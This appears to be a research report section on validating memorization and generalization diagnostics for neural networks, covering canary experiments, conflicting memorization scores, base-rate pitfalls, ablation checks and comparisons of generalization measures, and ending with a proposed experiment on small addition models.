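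Researchers can plant texts in a language model's training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models with 1 or 8 billion weights. Both models in a pair had almost the same training data, but one also received book passages, biographies and test questions. The researchers chose at random how many copies of each text to plant, usually 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller training set, which had 100 billion tokens. Because the number of copies was random, the texts with no copies are a fair comparison group, and researchers can estimate the effect of a given number of copies without retraining a model for each text.

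Six more models received the planted texts during only part of their training. When the texts appeared only in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them, and the checkpoints showed that a model can forget the texts once it stops seeing them. These checkpoints are public, so anyone can test a diagnostic on them. If the diagnostic's reading kept rising long after the last planted text, it would be tracking something other than memorization, perhaps the length of training.

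With real data, sometimes nobody knows the right answers, such as which patients a model trained on health records has memorized. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) therefore tries its test on simulated records first. With only 1% of the simulated data to learn from, the test identified 74% of the memorized cases, and it did better with more. Such an experiment shows that a test can find memorization, but measuring how often it finds memorization that isn't there requires a separate set of clean models.

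### Planted secrets may not behave like real ones

A canary is a made-up training record that contains a secret, such as a random four-digit code. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, tested how much the results depend on the design of the canaries. Their measure is

exposure = log₂ *N* − log₂ *r*

where *N* is the number of possible codes and *r* is the rank of the true code when the model orders them all by probability. With 10,000 possible codes, the exposure is 13.29 if the true code comes first and 1 if it comes 5,000th.

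In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to sort bank customers' questions by topic. For the canaries, the model also had to give the customer's code. During training, the code appeared in the prompt for some models and was blanked out for others. It was always hidden during testing.

| Canaries | Median exposure |
|---|---|
| Code blanked out in training, 16 appearances | 13.29 |
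| Code visible in training, 64 appearances | below 1.2 |
| 4 appearances, all other canaries equally frequent | 3.36 |
| 4 appearances, some other canaries more frequent | 13.29 |
| 8 appearances early in training | 3.68 |
| 8 appearances late in training | 13.29 |
| 8 appearances late in training, with a falling learning rate | 1.32 |

The models that could see the code had learned to copy it. When the researchers put a different code in the prompt, a model trained with 64 appearances copied the new one every time. It had stored almost nothing, although it had produced the original codes over and over in training. Comparing the two groups of models would be a good test of whether a diagnostic can distinguish computing from storing, because both learned to give the same codes, one by copying and the other from memory.

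The other rows make it hard to apply results from canaries to real data. The same code, appearing the same number of times, could look almost safe or fully memorized depending on when it appeared and what else was in the training set. Wei and colleagues found little interference between their planted texts, but they compared whole categories, such as biographies and test questions, while the canaries all had the same format. A diagnostic that detects canaries of only one design could easily miss memorized text of another kind, so researchers should vary the number, timing and context of the canaries before reporting a detection rate.

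### When the scores disagree

Even with planted text, researchers need a score to decide whether the model has memorized it, and the result can depend on which score they choose. Wei and colleagues found that one of their 8-billion-weight models had a measurably lower loss on Wikipedia passages with four planted copies than on passages with none. A test of exact recitation showed no difference until there were 16 copies. A diagnostic that flagged memorization at four copies would therefore be correct if judged by loss, but a false positive if judged by recitation.

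Fan, Zhuang and Li (2026), in *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts*, report cases in which scores conflict even more directly. They planted random strings in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that handles text and images, and then trained it further on data that didn't contain the strings. They wanted to know whether this further training damaged or revived the model's memory of them, and compared three scores. One was the average loss on the first 20 tokens of the answer, another was the loss on the secret itself, and the third was whether the model recited the secret when it always chose the most likely next token. The table shows the changes in loss, averaged over three runs:

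| Further training | First 20 tokens | Secret only | Recited before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating items on a screen | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 100% → 88% |
| Refusing harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 100% → 100% |
| Locating items on a screen, secrets only partly learned | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0% → 0% |

In the first case, the 20-token score shows no change, although the model had begun to make mistakes. In the second, it suggests damage, although the model still recited every secret. Both mismatches occurred because the first ten tokens in the window were ordinary wording before the secret, and the last four tokens of the secret fell outside it. In the third case, the score suggests that the model was recovering the secrets, but the loss on the complete secret rose and the model recited none of them.

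These effects are small. In the first case, the model failed on 7 of 60 attempts, all involving the same 3 of 20 strings, and with 16 tries at each, it produced 58 of the 60. Fan and colleagues picked the three cases out of 34 combinations after seeing the results, and two smaller models did not reproduce the full pattern. The study therefore shows that an experimenter can get a wrong answer about a string they planted themselves, but not how often the scores conflict. Fan and colleagues recommend measuring the loss on the whole secret, showing which tokens account for any change, sampling several answers, and comparing the secret with decoys in the same format.

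A different problem arises with natural text, because a model may reproduce a passage only because the passage is easy to predict. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* addresses this without retraining any models. It splits a passage into a beginning *p* and a continuation *s*, and counts the passage as memorized if

*P*(*s* | *p*) > *m* and *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*) > *n*

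Here *P*(*s* | *p*) is the probability that the model continues *p* with *s*, and *P*(*s*) is the average probability of *s* after 5,000 random passages from the training data. The first condition requires the model to be reasonably likely to produce *s* after *p*. The second requires *s* to be much more likely after *p* than after random passages. If a name has a probability of 0.2 after its own passage and an average of 0.1 after random ones, the ratio is only 2. If the average after random passages is 0.0001, the ratio is 2,000.

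For the largest models tested from two families, 55–90% of the passages that met the first condition failed the second. Even in a set of passages that each occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization on 50 passages, each of which required a separate retraining, and this is decent support for using the ratio to rank passages. The 55–90% figure depends on the threshold *n*, which the study sets at the average ratio for text known to be easy to predict. This choice doesn't guarantee any particular rate of false positives.

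The ratio also can't distinguish a stored sum from a computed one. Suppose a network that can add is given the prompt 37 + 48, and the random prompts are sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The network gives 85 a probability of 1 after 37 + 48 and an average probability of 0.0086 after the random prompts, because 86 of the 10,000 possible pairs add up to 85. The ratio is about 116, and it would be roughly the same for a network that looked up the answer in a table. The score is useful for setting aside names and stock phrases, but a test of whether a network stores or computes its answers needs tasks where the two methods give different answers on new inputs.

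### Cheaper measurements as rivals

A diagnostic that works on known cases still has to do better than easier measurements, like held-out loss, the number of training steps so far, and scores based on the model's outputs, such as its confidence. If adding the diagnostic to these doesn't improve predictions of memorization, it has failed as a monitor, although it may still help explain what the network is doing.

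Jiang and colleagues ran into this problem on a large scale when they compared more than 40 measures proposed as signs of how well a network generalizes. Their main analysis covered 2,187 image networks, one for each combination of three options for seven training settings, including depth, learning rate and weight decay. They scored each measure with Kendall's τ, which compares every pair of networks:

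τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

A pair is in the right order if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap between training and held-out accuracy. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.4 means 70% of the pairs are in the right order and 30% are in the wrong order.

They stopped training each network when its training loss reached about 0.01, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted generalization. The small differences in loss that remained still had a τ of 0.149 with the generalization gap. They also considered a hypothetical measure based only on a network's number of layers and otherwise random. Its τ would be 0.362, almost the same as the 0.373 of the path norm, a serious candidate that combines the weights along every route through a network.

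To expose such cases, Jiang and colleagues calculated τ separately for groups of networks that differed in only one setting, then averaged the results. The depth-only measure dropped to 0.11, while the path norm still scored 0.311. In developmental probing, the number of training steps can have the same effect as depth, and may have done so in the study of routes through OLMoE. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing different runs at the same step and training loss.

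A measure can track the true generalization gap closely and still score well below 1. Jiang and colleagues added random noise of about 2 percentage points to the true gap and treated the result as another measure. Its τ was only 0.714, because many of the networks generalized almost equally well. A diagnostic with a τ of 0.5 on these networks would therefore be better than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 suggests.

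### Thresholds, failed runs and base rates

Researchers can make almost any measure look good if they choose its threshold after seeing the results, so they should set the threshold on one group of runs and test it on another. PGDL, a collection of trained image networks used in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?* (2024), splits its tasks this way. Researchers can freely use some of the tasks to develop a measure, but they are supposed to evaluate it only once on the others.

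The test runs must include failures, in roughly the proportion expected in practice. In Lin and Wang's parity experiments, 177 of 1,000 runs generalized. Suppose someone has an alarm for coming generalization that goes off in 95% of the runs that generalize and 10% of the runs that don't:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 177 runs that generalize | 168 | 9 |
| 823 runs that don't | 82 | 741 |

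Of the 250 alarms, 168 (67%) are right. The alarm gives the right answer for 91% of all runs, but always predicting failure would be right for 82% without any measurement. If only 10 runs in 1,000 generalized, the same alarm would go off correctly about 10 times and wrongly 99 times, so only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of memorized and new examples can hide how many of its alarms would be false when memorization is rare. Zhang and colleagues tested their spikiness detector for copied images on 500 memorized and 500 new images for Stable Diffusion. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the new images, it caught 96.1% of the copies, so about 99% of its alarms in a balanced test would be right. If only one image in 1,000 were a copy, the same threshold would produce 961 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones per million images.

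Jaziri and colleagues ran a more realistic test of their copy detector, JER, at an early checkpoint of 60,000 training steps, when 7.7% of the model's outputs were copies. JER's AUROC was 0.940, about as good as later in training, but its AUPRC, which depends on how many alarms are correct, was only 0.504. That was still well above the best rival's 0.371 and the 0.077 expected from guessing. However, they recalibrated the detector at every checkpoint, so the results don't show whether a threshold chosen at step 60,000 would still work at step 260,000.

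There may also be too few confirmed cases of memorization to train a probe in the usual way. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers from only 1 to 10 positive examples. Adding hundreds or thousands of negative examples worked better than using equal numbers of each, and raised the AUROC of the best probes by about 0.05 on average. This is encouraging for anyone with thousands of normal checkpoints and only a few known to be memorizing, but the test sets were half positive, and neither task involved memorization.

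Many published tests have too few failed runs to support a claim about false alarms. If an alarm stays silent in all six runs where it should, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that the rate is below 5%, researchers would need 59 such runs with no false alarms.

### Removing what the alarm detects

A diagnostic can accurately flag memorization even if it detects only a side effect of it. If the diagnostic detects the structure that stores the memorized answers, removing that structure should leave the model unable to reproduce them and change little else. It fails this test if the model can still reproduce the answers, or if removing a random structure of the same size does just as much damage.

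*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports an intervention of this kind in Pythia-70M, a small language model. A probe could separate memorized sequences from similar ones, but removing the probe's direction from one layer hardly affected the model's ability to predict the memorized text. The largest change for any memorized sequence was 0.116 nats per token, or about 12% in the probability of each token. The model apparently made little use of the probed information at that layer. Over 20 tokens, however, a change of 12% per token makes the whole sequence about ten times more or less likely, so it is worth testing recitation as well.

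Merullo and colleagues had the opposite problem when they removed the flat directions from a language model. Recitation nearly disappeared, but the model's arithmetic score also fell by about a third. Their method passes the first part of the test but does less well on the requirement that "little else" change.

A measure can predict generalization well without being a cause of it. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) gives the example of a support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the smallest weights that separate two classes by a required margin. The size of those weights helps predict how well the classifier will do on new data. But doubling every weight after training leaves all its answers the same. The size of the weights was a result of how easy the data were to separate.

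Researchers can also change something that should make no difference and check that the diagnostic stays the same. In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis describe a way to do this for networks whose normalization layers cancel out the size of the weights. Raising the learning rate exponentially and adjusting the weight decay to match makes the weights grow enormously, but at every step the network computes exactly the same function as it would have without the change. Any measure that grows with the weights is responding to their scale. Reblitz-Richardson's noise test, for example, needs a check like this.

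Penalizing a measure during training is a less reliable experiment. Jiang and colleagues point out that the penalty can make training harder for unrelated reasons. If generalization doesn't improve, that may be because ordinary training was already keeping the measure low.

### Other networks, other tasks

Most of the diagnostics discussed so far have worked on one or two kinds of network. The large comparisons of generalization measures show how much can go wrong when the setting changes. The table gives τ for four measures that Jiang and colleagues tested. A positive value means that the measure rises with the gap between training and held-out accuracy, as it is supposed to:

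| Measure | All networks | Average over single settings | Only depth varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharpness, adjusted for weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Sharpness, original version | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| Spectral bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |

Sharpness measures how easily changes to the weights raise the loss. The spectral bound is based on how strongly each layer can amplify its input. It comes from a mathematical guarantee about generalization, yet it correlated with generalization in the wrong direction for every setting. The original version of sharpness looks good on average, but it put about two-thirds of the pairs in the wrong order when only the amount of dropout varied.

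Dziugaite and colleagues concluded that these measures should not be judged by their average error. If a measure is always right in nine settings and always wrong in a tenth, its average error is only 10%, but in the tenth setting it does worse than random guessing. The team tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks that differed in one respect, such as depth or the amount of training data. For every measure, they found at least one kind of comparison in which it predicted the wrong direction every time.

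They also left out comparisons in which the difference in generalization was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Of the 4,000 comparisons for network width, only 328 remained. Including the others would have meant scoring measures partly on how well they predicted noise.

Judging a measure by its worst result is very strict when there are thousands of settings. Some measures did well in most of them, and nearly all predicted the effect of more training data correctly, with failures mostly in shallow, narrow networks. A monitor can still be useful if developers know where it fails. The worst case matters because, unlike an average, it shows them where that is.

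Later work has found similar problems. *A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking* (2024) reports that most existing measures disagreed with measured generalization, although it used its own metric for the comparison. Zhang and Louis trained the same type of network to recognize clothing and changed only the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. On the smallest training sets, one measure, the path norm, went from about 100,000 to about 0.1, while the error on new images barely changed. Another measure, often considered one of the most reliable, hardly changed with the optimizer but gave nearly the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and photographs, which differ in difficulty.

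One proposal is to put every new measure through a minimum set of checks. Researchers should vary the learning rate and optimizer, test the measure on easier and harder data, and keep recording it after the network has fitted its training data perfectly. Under this proposal, continued drift after that point counts against the measure. This last check needs changing for grokking, where a diagnostic should detect the drift that follows perfect training accuracy. A fairer check would compare runs that later generalize with runs that never do, and count the drift as a fault only if it looks the same in both.

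Zhang and Louis prefer a measure that estimates how likely a network with random weights is to fit the training data. It tracked the difficulty of the data well, but it is the same for every training run with the same data and type of network, so it couldn't be used to monitor an individual run.

Large collections of models are now available for such comparisons. Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues (2021), in *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures*, compared measures that apply to single layers, including at different stages of training, and released the networks they used. *ODP-Bench* (2025) covers 10 methods for predicting how well a model will do on unlabelled data that differ from its training data, with 1,444 models and 29 datasets. These methods could serve as strong baselines for any diagnostic meant to detect shortcuts. A similar collection for developmental probing would need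 checkpoints from whole training runs, including the failed runs that researchers normally discard.

A diagnostic may stop being informative once developers train models to score well on it, because training can change the score without changing how the model solves the task.

### A proposed experiment

The following experiment is this report's own proposal. It uses the small addition models of Du and colleagues, which first learned to add and later memorized the wrong answers in their training data.

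Researchers would train 200 matched pairs of models on four-digit sums. Both models in a pair would start from the same weights and receive the same problems in the same order, with wrong answers for 5% of the problems. For one model, each of those problems would have the same wrong answer every time, which the model could memorize. For the other, the wrong answer would change each time the problem came up, so the data would be equally noisy but have no fixed errors to memorize.

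The diagnostic has to predict the first checkpoint at which a model gives the fixed wrong answer on 10% of the mislabelled problems. Any alarm in a twin is a false alarm. Checkpoints would have to be close together, perhaps every 50 steps, because the change can begin quickly.

The researchers could use the first 100 pairs in any way they liked to choose a layer, a probe and a threshold. They would then publish those choices, and another group would train the remaining 100 pairs with new random seeds and apply the threshold once. The same procedure would test whether the probe outperforms the number of training steps, the training loss, and the model's average confidence in its answers. The training loss is probably the hardest to outperform, because it should start to fall as soon as the model begins to store the wrong answers.

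The researchers would also remove the structure that the diagnostic had detected from the models that had memorized the errors. In copies of the same models, they would remove a random structure of equal size. Only the first removal should make the models give correct sums again on the mislabelled problems, and accuracy on new sums should stay within a percentage point of its original level. Finally, they would repeat the test on subtraction and on a model ten times as large, without changing the procedure or the threshold.

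More than one false alarm among the 100 twins would refute the claim that the false-alarm rate is reliably below 5%. The diagnostic would also fail as an early warning if any of the rivals typically raised an alarm just as early, with a threshold that allowed no more false alarms. It would fail in this way even if the removal experiment showed that the diagnostic had found exactly where the wrong answers were stored.
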